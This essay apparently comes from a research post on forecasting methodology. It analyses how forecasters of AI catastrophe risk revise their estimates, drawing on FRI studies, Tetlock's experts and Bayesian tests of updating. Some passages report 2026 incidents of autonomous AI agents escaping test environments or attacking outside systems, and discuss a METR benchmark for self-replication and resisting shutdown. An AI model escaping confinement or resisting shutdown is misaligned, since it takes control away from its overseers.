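Some of this perseverance may be reasonable, because an invented case can remind people of true examples or of a real mechanism they had overlooked. But Anderson and colleagues note that students assigned at random to opposite cases came away with opposite beliefs, which can't both be true. They also mention other experiments in which false impressions of people's persuasiveness and logical ability survived in the same way.

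This matters for forecasting studies because they ask participants to explain their forecasts, as FRI did at every stage of the XPT. Written reasons help a researcher interpret a forecast, but writing them may make it harder for the forecaster to abandon it. Anderson and colleagues proposed that people explain the opposite conclusion as well, though they did not test this. Charles Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried something similar in 1984 with people judging studies of the death penalty. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little good, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way worked much better.

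Before asking for any numbers on a crux, a researcher can ask each forecaster to write two short explanations: why the event would be a bad sign, and why it would mean little or even be reassuring. The researcher can also ask what the estimate would be if the event were reported and then retracted. A forecaster who wouldn't return to her original estimate should be able to name something else she would have learned.

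### Small steps

Real forecasters seldom receive a single decisive piece of evidence. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) studied how forecasters revise their estimates over time, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. They measured how often each forecaster changed an estimate, how large the changes were and how often the forecaster restated the previous figure.

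The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to either repeat their first estimate or make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters also tended to know more about the subject, read more and be more open-minded, so the small steps may be more a sign of good forecasting than a cause of it. An experiment helps separate the two. The researchers report in Scientific American that they gave about half of their subjects, chosen at random, an hour of forecasting training. The trained group made smaller, more frequent changes and was more accurate. But training can improve forecasts in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the smaller steps caused the greater accuracy.

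Small updates add up, so making them is not necessarily conservative. Ten pieces of news that each raise the odds by 5% will take a forecaster from 5% to about 8%, as far as one moderately alarming event would. A forecaster who waits for something dramatic before changing her estimate may look resilient for years only because she has ignored each piece of news as too small to matter. But someone who changes her estimate every week may be reacting to noise. We can't tell good updating from bad by counting the changes unless we can also measure accuracy, and we have no such measure for forecasts about 2100.

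### Correcting a rise from 5% to 8%

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, gives a crux a 20% chance, and says that she would go up to 8% if it happened. A researcher suspects that she is underreacting with an exponent of 0.6. The correction takes four steps:

1. Convert both estimates to odds. 5% is 0.0526 and 8% is 0.0870.
2. Divide the second by the first. The forecaster has treated the event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.65.
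3. Undo the exponent by raising 1.65 to the power 1/0.6. This gives 2.31.
4. Multiply the original odds by 2.31 and convert back. The odds are 0.1215, or a probability of 10.8%.

The estimate if the crux doesn't happen must also fall, from 4.25% to 3.5%, so that the two estimates still average 5%. (Applying the exponent to both answers separately would give 10.8% and 3.8%, which average 5.2%.) The expected update roughly doubles, from 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

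Other exponents give very different results:

| Assumed exponent | Risk if the crux happens | Risk if it doesn't | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15.6% | 2.4% | 4.2 points |
| 0.6 | 10.8% | 3.5% | 2.3 points |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 1.6 points |
| 1 (no correction) | 8.0% | 4.25% | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 0.5 points |

The experiments don't single out 0.6 as the right exponent. The curve from Augenblick and colleagues would change the 8% to 7.8%, because a likelihood ratio of 1.65 is just below their crossover. Allowing for base-rate neglect could reverse the correction. If the forecaster's answer reflected an exponent of 0.6 on the evidence and 0.88 on her starting odds (the average Benjamin found for evidence shown in sequence), the right answer would be 6.3% rather than 10.8%.

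These figures are therefore a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a result depends on an assumption. They don't measure the forecaster's error because, unlike in an experiment with bags of chips, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for an AI crux. The exponent doesn't show whether a forecaster who says 8% believes the ratio is 2.31 and is underreacting to it, or believes it is 1.65 and is updating on it exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

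A researcher should publish the uncorrected answers and check whether her conclusions hold across a range of exponents. If one crux ranks above another only when the exponent is below 0.5, she shouldn't rely on the ranking. She can also ask the forecaster the question again in a different form. An answer of 8% implies that the crux would happen in 32% of the futures that end in catastrophe and 19% of those that don't. An answer of 10.8% implies 43% and 19%. If the forecaster sees both pairs and says that 43% is closer to what she believes, that is a better reason to raise her 8% than any average from poker-chip experiments.

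## Comparing predicted updates with what forecasters did later

If a forecaster says she would go from 5% to 8% after some event, she has made a prediction about herself that a researcher can check once the event has happened. Her predicted update is the change she said the event would cause, and her realized update is the change she reports afterward. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well anyone makes conditional forecasts like theirs, and that such forecasts lack the feedback that ordinary forecasts get when a question resolves. They also suspect that people may not update as they say they will.

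### The follow-up procedure

1. Record all four estimates and the date, and have the forecaster describe the event she is imagining.
2. Before anyone knows the answer, write down who will decide whether the event has happened, on what evidence and by what date.
3. Ask for the four estimates again just before the answer is due. If the event could come at any time, ask every three months and use the latest set.
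4. Ask for P(U) within a few days of the answer, before reminding the forecaster what she predicted.
5. Have her list any other news that has moved her since the last round, with the direction and rough size of each effect.
6. Show her the prediction and ask her to explain any difference.

The estimates just before the event matter because news often leaks. Alice started at 20%, gave her crux a 35% chance and said she would go up to 28% if it happened. Suppose she gave those answers in January, and by June press reports have raised her probability of the crux to 90%. If the reports told her nothing else, her forecast should already be 26.8%, and the official announcement should add only 1.2 points. A researcher who had only the January prediction and the estimates from just before and after the announcement would see a rise of 1.2 points instead of the predicted eight, and might conclude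 that Alice had ignored the evidence. Comparing her January estimate with one from July, after the announcement, would show the full eight points, but would also include the effects of any other news from those six months.

Alice's starting point may also change for unrelated reasons. Suppose that by June, progress on alignment has lowered her forecast to 12%, and no information about the crux has come out. We should no longer expect the event to move her to 28%. Her January answers imply a likelihood ratio of 1.56 for the event, which would move her from 12% to 17.5%. This calculation assumes that the progress on alignment hasn't changed what the event would mean to her, so it is safer to ask her again than to calculate her new answer.

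### Resolution rules that have to last seven years

Some of FRI's questions from 2023 have unclear or inconsistent rules. The ten-minute version of the METR question depends on what METR itself determines, while the one-hour version also counts findings from a project with similar objectives. If a government institute found the three dangerous abilities and METR did not, the one-hour version could resolve "yes" and the ten-minute version "no". The one-hour version also gives a deadline of December 31, 2030, while the ten-minute version says "by 2030" without specifying whether that includes the year 2030. FRI did specify this in its question on economic growth, where "by 2070" includes the year 2070.

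The question about alignment researchers has a bigger gap. It depends on whether three of five named people will say that their probability of catastrophe has halved, but it doesn't include their original probabilities or a start date for measuring the change. A researcher whose estimate went from 20% to 40% and back to 20% could reasonably answer either way. FRI could have prevented this by asking the five researchers for their estimates in 2023.

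Rules can also change after people have started answering. FRI clarified the one-hour question on warning shots on May 10 and May 16, 2023, during the last weeks of the study. The clarifications excluded drops in a company's market value and violence that could plausibly have happened without AI. Anyone who had already forecast and didn't revise had answered a slightly different question. Open Philanthropy, whose researchers were to settle several of the questions, has also changed its name, to Coefficient Giving. A rule that depends on an organization should specify who takes over if that organization is renamed, merged or closed.

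### Why a prediction and an update may differ

The forecaster may have overreacted or underreacted to the news. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so a forecaster might update more than she predicted after a routine announcement and less than she predicted after a disaster. But the prediction itself may have been wrong. In the experiment by Aina and colleagues, people updated less when they imagined a ball than when they saw one. A realized update somewhat larger than the predicted one could therefore mean that the prediction was too small and that seeing the event corrected it.

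Other news may have arrived at the same time, so the forecaster lists the news that affected her forecast. The list is only a rough guide, because people often can't tell which of several reports changed their minds. It is most useful when she writes it before seeing her old prediction, since afterwards she has a reason to look for news that explains the gap.

The event may also have been unlike the one Alice imagined. Her 28% is an average over every way the crux could happen. Suppose she thinks a "yes" has an 80% chance of being mild, which would take her to 22%, and a 20% chance of being severe, which would take her to 52%. The weighted average is 28%. If the mild case happens, she should go to 22%, even though that is only a quarter of the move her recorded answer predicted.

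A single event therefore can't show much about a forecaster. Asking more people about the same event helps less than it seems to, because if the mild case occurs, they are all responding to it. A researcher needs many events, preferably on different subjects, and can then compare the total realized update with the total predicted update. If forecasters consistently move half as far as they said they would, chance and mild cases are unlikely to explain the shortfall.

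### Tetlock's test of political experts

Philip Tetlock, who later co-founded FRI, ran a test of this kind on specialists in world politics and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts had theories about the forces at work in places such as the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. Tetlock asked each expert how confident they were in their own theory, how likely various outcomes were if that theory was right, and how likely they were if the main rival theory was right. Bayes's rule uses these answers to give the confidence the expert should have in their theory after each outcome. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked the experts again how confident they were.

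In an invented example, an expert is 75% confident in her theory. She gives an outcome a 20% chance if her theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival theory is right. The outcome happens. Her odds on her theory should fall from 3:1 to 1:1, which lowers her confidence by 25 points, to 50%. If she says 70%, she has moved five points, a fifth of the change her earlier answers imply.

Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and are readier to doubt them, a distinction popularized by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Experts generally became more confident when events went their way. When events went against them, they tended to lower their confidence by less than their own answers required, and hedgehogs fell further short than foxes.

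The experts who had been wrong seldom admitted to ignoring the evidence. They defended their theories in ways that are easy to imagine in a dispute about AI:

- The conditions for the forecast were never met. ("I said that safety testing would work if developers took it seriously, and they didn't.")
- Something from outside interfered. ("Without the war, regulation would have passed.")
- It almost happened. ("The system would have escaped if one engineer had been on holiday.")
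- It will happen later. ("I was wrong about 2030, not about the danger.")
- It was the right mistake to make. ("Better to have worried too much than too little.")
- The world is too unpredictable for one result to count, or an unlikely outcome simply happened to occur.

Any of these arguments can be true. Events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But Tetlock's experts used such arguments mainly after they had been wrong. Someone who believes near misses matter should also become less confident after a success that nearly went the other way, but few people do. A researcher can test for this by asking all forecasters the same questions about luck and timing, including those whose predictions came true.

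Tetlock also asked experts to recall their earlier probabilities, and they tended to remember having given the actual outcome a higher chance than they had. A written record of the predicted updates is therefore essential. Suppose a skeptic said in 2023 that a METR finding would move her forecast to 1%. If her forecast after the finding is 0.2%, and she remembers 0.2% as her prediction, she will sincerely believe that she updated as she said she would.

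Tetlock's method can't be copied exactly for a forecast about 2100. Like Tetlock, a researcher can wait until the outcome of a crux is known before asking forecasters for their new confidence. But Tetlock's outcomes bore directly on the experts' theories, while a crux about AI in 2030 may be only loosely connected to a catastrophe decades later. This leaves more room for honest disagreement about what the outcome means for the forecast.

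### Policy news in the spring of 2023

FRI's study offers a small hint of a mismatch. Rosenberg and colleagues report that concerned participants often didn't expect to update much if particular policies were adopted. Yet during the two months of the study, three of them lowered their estimates and gave reactions to AI risk or the prospect of regulation as the reason:

| Start | End | Reason given | Change in the odds |
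|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Public opinion had shifted and leading figures had signed a statement on AI risk, which made a slowdown more likely | Divided by 3.5 |
| 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than the participant had expected | Divided by 1.3 |
| 21% | 18% | The participant had thought harder about regulation, which the original estimate left out | Divided by 1.2 |

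Rosenberg and colleagues say that this seems inconsistent with what the group had predicted. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The participant who went from 60% to 30% said the policy outlook was only part of the reason. The participant who went from 21% to 18% was mostly correcting an omission, and nobody can predict the effect of a consideration they haven't thought of. The one who went from 25% to 20% had expected a serious reaction and saw a stronger one, and a coherent forecaster should update in response to such a surprise.

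Another difference is that the questions concerned specific laws and agreements, while the participants were reacting to a general change in attitudes. Some of those questions, such as the one about a six-month pause, produced large predicted updates, but the one about mandatory testing made no difference to the median. A participant might expect little from any single law but see politicians' sudden interest as a sign that many useful things could follow.

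One discrepancy is harder to explain. FRI asked whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem by 2030. The concerned group's median risk was 25% if this happened and 20.5% if it didn't, which suggests they saw public alarm as a sign of slightly higher risk. But in the spring of 2023, at least one participant halved a 60% estimate partly because public attention was growing. Both responses make sense if people become as worried as FRI's question described only after something has gone badly wrong. Participants also had just ten minutes to answer, so they may have pictured the disaster behind the alarm without considering the response to it.

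FRI didn't design the study to test whether forecasters updated as they had predicted. Three people changed their forecasts, their reasons overlap, and the group medians don't show what each of them had predicted. The follow-up procedure would have required each participant to predict in advance how a specific change in attitudes, such as a statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, would affect their forecast.

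### What happened to the forecasts from 2022

The XPT provides more examples of surprising results. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

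| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The Olympiad gold medal came about five years before the experts' median date of 2030 and about ten years before the superforecasters' median date.

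These results favor the experts as forecasters of AI progress, though how strongly is hard to say. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because all of them depended on rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who underestimated that improvement would be wrong several times. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, which overstates the evidence. Its true strength is probably much closer to that of one result than to that of four independent ones.

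The accuracy scores don't show that the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. The scores also cover subjects that have little to do with AI. For example, both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Experts expected plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air to remove 0.60 million tons in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A correlation based only on AI questions might look different, but it would be very uncertain because there are so few of them.

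Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Over a few years, then, someone who never revises an estimate can score well, which is a reason not to treat accuracy on such questions as a sign that a forecaster responds well to evidence.

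In 2022, FRI didn't ask forecasters how an Olympiad gold medal for AI would change their estimates of extinction risk, so there is no predicted update to compare with what they did later. The nearest substitute is a question in the 2023 study about whether AI would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. The skeptics' median risk was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, so a mathematical breakthrough would have made the median participant in that group slightly less worried. Participants gave these answers in ten minutes, and the question was about a different achievement. Still, a superforecaster who was astonished by the gold medal but didn't change her estimate of extinction risk may have done what she would have predicted. Judging whether that is reasonable would require asking why she thinks AI's abilities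 matter so little to the risk.

### When a condition arrives early

FRI's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk comes closer to testing a predicted update. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The experts' median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

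Most of the experts thought that AI would not do this until after 2030. Testing with SecureBio, a research organization that works on preventing pandemics, then suggested that a model released in the spring of 2025 had already done it. The experts had been wrong about P(C), which isn't direct evidence of whether they were right about the risk given C. But their conditional forecast now applied, so if they had meant it, the median expert should have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to about 1.5% on learning the result.

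An expert could have a good reason to update less than they predicted. Someone who imagined AI passing the test in 2032 may have pictured models that were also better at planning, ordering supplies and guiding a beginner through an experiment. A model that passed in 2025 might lack those abilities, so the result could be less alarming than the one the expert had in mind when forecasting 1.5%. Passing a written test is also different from making people more capable. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, but studies of how much AI helps people carry out real tasks have been an exception.

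An expert could also have reason to update more if a result comes early, because that leaves less time to prepare safeguards. To allow for this, a researcher can ask for the conditional estimate at two dates: "What would the risk be if this happened next year, and what would it be if it happened in 2032?" If the answers differ a lot, the date is part of the evidence, and the crux should specify it.

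FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may eventually supply better data. Its members give new forecasts over several years on AI's abilities, adoption and effects on society. By 2026, the evidence was clearer on abilities, which most forecasters had underestimated, than on adoption, social effects or risk. Repeated surveys record how forecasts change, but to test predicted updates, researchers also have to ask members in advance how particular results would change their estimates, then ask the same people for new estimates once the results are known. Comparing the panel's medians isn't enough, because the median may change when members join or leave.

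### Where the two main cruxes stand

The METR question and the question about superforecasters changing their minds should both be treated as open in October 2026. The METR question could resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030.

In several incidents in 2026, autonomous AI agents got out of test environments or attacked outside systems. These incidents are relevant to the question but don't settle it, because an agent that breaks into a computer hasn't necessarily shown that it can plan its own replication, gather the resources to survive, and resist being switched off. An evaluator also has to reach a conclusion about all three abilities. Counting an incident as a "yes" because it seems similar to the event would defeat the purpose of written criteria.

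However, forecasters should revise their forecasts before the question resolves if the probability of the finding changes. For example, a skeptic in 2023 might have given the finding a 1% chance and said that it would raise her risk forecast from 0.1% to 1%. If recent incidents have raised her probability of the finding to 30%, her 2023 answers imply that her risk forecast should now be about 0.36%. She may have a reason to give a different number, but if her forecast is still 0.1%, she can't consistently believe both that the finding has a 30% chance and that it would raise her forecast to 1%. A researcher could ask the original 22 participants for these numbers today.

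The question about superforecasters depends on a survey in 2030, so an earlier survey can't resolve it. Even if the median were above 5% in 2027, it could fall again by 2030. The wording also needs clarifying before then. In FRI's full list of questions, this one is about "AI X-risk", but the 0.38% given for comparison is the XPT's median for extinction, and the two differ if a permanent collapse counts as an existential catastrophe. The result could also depend on who replies. If people who are worried about AI are more willing to take another survey about it, the median could rise without anyone changing their mind. Comparing each person's answer in 2030 with their own answer in 2022 would address this.

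Most of the skeptics are XPT superforecasters, so some of them may help determine the answer. FRI should ask them for their estimates before telling them the group's result. If the group's median stays below 5%, the participants' earlier answers predict a risk of about 0.02% for the median skeptic and 17% for the median concerned participant, ignoring anything else they have learned since. If it reaches 5%, the predictions are 1% and 28%.

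### Testing a series of estimates

Some forecasters have recorded a series of ordinary estimates but no conditional ones. The test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to betting and option prices also works on these series.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show that if a forecaster follows Bayes's rule, the expected movement in their forecast (the sum of the squared changes) equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p × (1 − p) and p is the forecast probability.

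Alice's crux is an example with a single step. Her forecast has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points to 28% and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3 points to 15.7%. Written as proportions, the squared changes average 0.0034, weighted by their chances. Her uncertainty is 0.16 today and would be 0.2016 at 28% or 0.1323 at 15.7%, for a weighted average of 0.1566. The expected drop in uncertainty is therefore also 0.0034. The two amounts match because her possible later estimates average 20%, which is her current estimate. They also match over a longer series, since they match at every step.

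Now take two forecasters who each report five monthly estimates:

| | Estimates | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20%, 30%, 18%, 27%, 20% | 0.0374 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 20%, 17%, 14%, 12%, 10% | 0.0026 | 0.07 |

Forecaster A has excess movement because she made four large changes but ended where she began, no less uncertain. If this happens repeatedly, she is probably treating passing news as stronger evidence than it is. Random reporting errors can also produce excess movement. A forecaster whose real opinion stays at 20%, but who reports 18% or 22% at random every month, will accumulate about 0.01 of movement in a year, as much as one genuine change of ten points would produce.

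Forecaster B's estimate has moved much less than her uncertainty has fallen. She may be reacting too little, or her series may be one of the quiet ones, since the rule holds only on average. If catastrophe usually gives some warning, most futures will consist of uneventful months in which her estimate drifts down, and a few will contain a shock that raises it sharply. The large movements in those few futures balance the small ones in the rest. Tests of AI risk forecasts during a quiet period will therefore find too little movement even if every forecaster is reasoning perfectly.

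The same problem arises with FRI's concerned group. Between the first and final estimates, the 11 participants' total movement was 0.107 and their total fall in uncertainty was 0.103, which looks like almost perfect updating. But the participant who went from 60% to 30% accounts for 0.09 of the movement. Without that person, the movement is 0.017 and the fall is 0.073, which looks like a severe underreaction. Neither result means much, because the test needs many separate questions. These participants all forecast the same catastrophe while reading the same news over the same two months, so their forecasts amount to little more than one question.

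It can still be used for distant outcomes, though, because the two sides should match over any stretch of time, so nobody has to know whether the catastrophe happens. A researcher could collect forecasts on dozens of questions about AI, medicine, trade and war, and look for forecasters whose estimates swing too much across all of them.

The test can't flag a forecaster who never changes her forecast. Her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both zero every month, so they always match, whether she has nothing left to learn from the news or is ignoring it.

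## Deciding why an estimate did not move

A forecaster may keep the same estimate of AI risk for years because the estimate is resilient, with so much evidence behind it that the news makes little difference. Or she may be entrenched, failing to update on evidence that, by her own account, should change her estimate. The news may also have been undiagnostic (about equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming), in which case she was right to ignore it.

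Her estimate looks the same in all three cases, so a researcher has to compare other things:

| | Resilience | Entrenchment | Undiagnostic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio she gives the event | Often far from 1, but earlier evidence outweighs it | Far from 1, but her estimate doesn't follow from it | Close to 1, even for a newcomer to the subject |
| Her reasons | She can name the earlier evidence and say what would outweigh it | They would excuse any result, or they change after each event | She can say why the event would be just as common in safe futures |
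| Several events together | Her estimate moves further with each independent sign | She explains each one away separately and stays put | More events of the same kind make no difference, but another kind might |
| After the event | She moves about as far as she predicted | She moves less than she predicted, or decides that the event meant something else | She stays where she was, as she predicted |

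An estimate can stay the same both because it is resilient and because the evidence is undiagnostic. Ana, who knows that her coin is fair, thinks a head on the first toss is equally likely whether or not the second toss lands heads, so her likelihood ratio is 1. Ben, who knows nothing about the coin, has a ratio of 2. The first toss is undiagnostic for Ana only because she already knows the coin is fair. A researcher can find out whether a forecaster is in Ana's position by asking what knowledge she is relying on, and whether the event would have changed her estimate before she had that knowledge.

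Entrenchment is hard to prove because proof depends on the forecaster's own account. One of FRI's ten-minute questions asked whether AI would have general robotic abilities by 2030, shown by assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Rosenberg and colleagues report that Flint, a skeptic, gave this a 75% chance and would have kept a risk estimate of 1.1% either way. Yet Flint wrote that extinction would first require AI "with major physical penetration in our lives", which suggests that progress in robotics should matter to the estimate.

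An estimate can stay the same for good reasons. Somebody who already expects capable robots can't learn much from a "yes", and after a "no" the robots could still arrive in the following 70 years. Building a toy car is also much easier than running a power station. Flint's answers would contradict each other only if Flint thought such robots were much more likely to appear by 2030 in futures that end in catastrophe, and FRI didn't ask about that.

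### A skeptic who would multiply the odds by ten

Suppose a skeptic's answers match her group's medians on the one-hour METR question. Her estimate starts at 0.1%, and she would raise it to 1% if METR made the finding, so she treats the finding as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten. But she gives the finding only a 1% chance. Her estimate therefore has a 1% chance of rising by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of falling by 0.009 points, which makes her expected update 0.018 points.

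She has named an event that would make her ten times as worried, so these answers don't suggest a closed mind. Her expected update is small because she doubts that the event will happen. Karger gave the same explanation for the skeptics' low score on this question when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him.

However, the three medians come from different people, and perhaps nobody gave this combination of answers. If somebody had, the question's VOI for that person would have been about 0.00006, some 80 times the median VOI that FRI reports for the skeptics. Here she is beside three real participants:

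| | P(U) today | P(C) | P(U) if C happens | Likelihood ratio | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative skeptic | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10 | 0.018 points |
| Blake, skeptic | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 1.1 | 0.006 points |
| Flint, skeptic | 1.1% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.2 | 0.004 points |
| Riley, concerned | 30% | 55% | 35% | 1.3 | 5.5 points |

All three skeptics have tiny expected updates, but Karger's explanation doesn't fit Blake or Flint. Their estimates would hardly change even if METR made the finding, because they consider it almost no evidence either way. The explanation fits Kim better, because Kim's estimate would rise from 0.02% to 5%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 260.

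Riley's expected update is about 300 times the illustrative skeptic's, even though Riley treats the finding as much weaker evidence. The size of an expected update can depend more on a forecaster's initial probability and how likely she thinks the finding is than on how strong she considers the evidence.

### Other causes of small updates

Most of FRI's cruxes covered seven years, but the catastrophe could come at any time in the next 77. The illustrative skeptic's answers imply that METR would make its finding by 2030 in 10% of the futures that end in catastrophe and 1% of the others. So she expects no such warning by 2030 in nine out of ten catastrophes, perhaps because she expects the danger to come much later. James, one of the real skeptics, reported having a "substantially different" view of the risk for the 22nd century or beyond.

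Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning sign appears by 2030 in 2% of safe futures, 50% of futures where catastrophe comes early, and 2% of futures where it comes late. If a fifth of catastrophes come early, the sign's likelihood ratio is 5.8. If only one in 20 does, the ratio is 2.2. Two forecasters who agree completely about what an early catastrophe would look like could therefore still disagree about the strength of the evidence, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is to come early.

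A researcher can test whether a short deadline kept the estimate from moving by asking the same question with a deadline of 2050 or 2070. If the forecaster's likelihood ratio rises a lot, the short deadline was probably the reason. But a longer deadline doesn't always help. FRI's question about economic growth ran to 2070 and was still almost uninformative for the skeptics.

Poorly designed questions can also hide a forecaster's willingness to update. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post found several definitions confusing, and thought that for models built to run on specialized hardware, one criterion was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. If a "yes" requires meeting every criterion on a list, including the hardest, a forecaster may give it a tiny probability even though she would update strongly if an easier one were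 met. Asking about each criterion separately avoids this problem.

Individual updates can cancel out in a median. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, the concerned group's median risk estimate would be 26%, close to its initial 25%, even though six of the 11 members would have become less worried and five more worried. One person's reasons for updating can also offset each other. Riley thought that a METR finding would make a good policy response more likely but also mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out".

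Finally, FRI didn't ask participants how they would respond to several events together. Suppose the illustrative skeptic learned of three events, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, and each as informative after the others as it would have been alone. The first would raise her forecast to about 1%, the second to 9% and the third to 50%. If all three were evidence of the same fact, she might reasonably stay near 1%. A resilient forecaster should be able to say how much the events overlap. If she says that they don't overlap at all but would still leave her at 1%, she is contradicting what she said about each of them.

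### When the same evidence drives people apart

In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two people can move their estimates in opposite directions after the same event and both be reasoning correctly. If they agree on how likely the event is with and without a catastrophe, they have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. But the chance of the event often depends on a further fact, and if they disagree about that fact, the event can lower one person's estimate and raise the other's.

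For example, suppose a laboratory reports that an AI system has dangerous abilities, and the further fact is whether testing of AI systems is any good. Lena and Omar agree on the chance of such a report in every case:

| | If a catastrophe is coming | If it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is good | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Testing is poor | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Reports of dangerous systems are more common in safe futures if testing is good, because developers find those systems early and fix them. If testing is poor, testers notice only the most dangerous systems, so a report is a bad sign.

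Lena is sure that testing is good and starts at 5%. Omar is sure that it is poor and starts at 20%. After the report, Lena goes down to 2.6% and Omar goes up to 50%. The gap between them has grown from 15 points to 47, although they agree on every number in the table and neither has reasoned incorrectly. The gap would still grow if each were only 90% sure about testing and thought its quality was unrelated to whether a catastrophe was coming. They would then end at 3% and 42%.

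Jern and his colleagues also ran an experiment in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions that this kind of analysis predicts. (Dorst's word puzzles illustrate a different way for rational people to drift apart.)

Some of FRI's concerned participants disagreed about the METR question much as Lena and Omar did. Zoe would have been a bit less worried after a finding, because it would show that people were testing well enough to reveal the behavior by 2030. Xander would have gone from 35% to 45%, because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. A researcher who gets answers like these can ask each forecaster to assume that the disputed fact is settled and give their estimates again. If Lena assumed that testing was poor but still found the report reassuring, she would contradict her own table.

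This defense is also easy to abuse. After an unwelcome event, anyone can think of another fact to explain why their estimate shouldn't change, much as Tetlock's experts found reasons why their failed forecasts didn't count. The defense is more convincing when the forecaster named that fact before the event.

### Worldview, motive or loyalty

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differing worldviews, including how much people trust theoretical arguments. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everybody after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living alongside something smarter than itself. Over two months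 of discussion, they heard many arguments but saw little new evidence about what AI would do.

If that account is right, the estimates stayed the same over two months mostly because participants saw little diagnostic evidence, not because the estimates were resilient, and they could still be fragile. Resilience requires a lot of evidence, and some participants on both sides were open about not having it. Stella, from the concerned group, called the basis of the forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". Gus, a skeptic, considered long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable.

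Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that influences other than evidence and argument keep people disagreeing, and mention research on motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes affect their conclusions. A 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda provides good evidence of this. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but there was no such difference among the men. The men were a useful comparison because the heavy consumers among them presumably knew as much about caffeine as the women did but had no reason to want the article to be wrong. FRI's study had no such comparison group, so it can't separate what participants wanted to believe from what they knew.

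Group loyalty may also explain why an estimate did not move, since each group's best crux for 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers' opinions as evidence than going along with them, but leave testing this to future work. A researcher could ask a forecaster to imagine that her peers had changed their minds and that she had read all their reasons and found nothing new. If she would still move her estimate most of the way toward theirs, new information probably doesn't explain the change.

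The skeptics also tended to spend more time on each question and meet more of their deadlines, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as a possible sign of conscientiousness. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. This evidence is weak, and a difference in personality wouldn't show which group was misjudging the risk.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who had more reason to be biased. One reader, a superforecaster who had worked on the XPT but not on the 2023 study, thought the concerned group did. The reader argued that its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right, and that stories of apocalypse and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The reader added that when careful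 people spend many hours on a long argument and remain unconvinced, the argument probably isn't very good.

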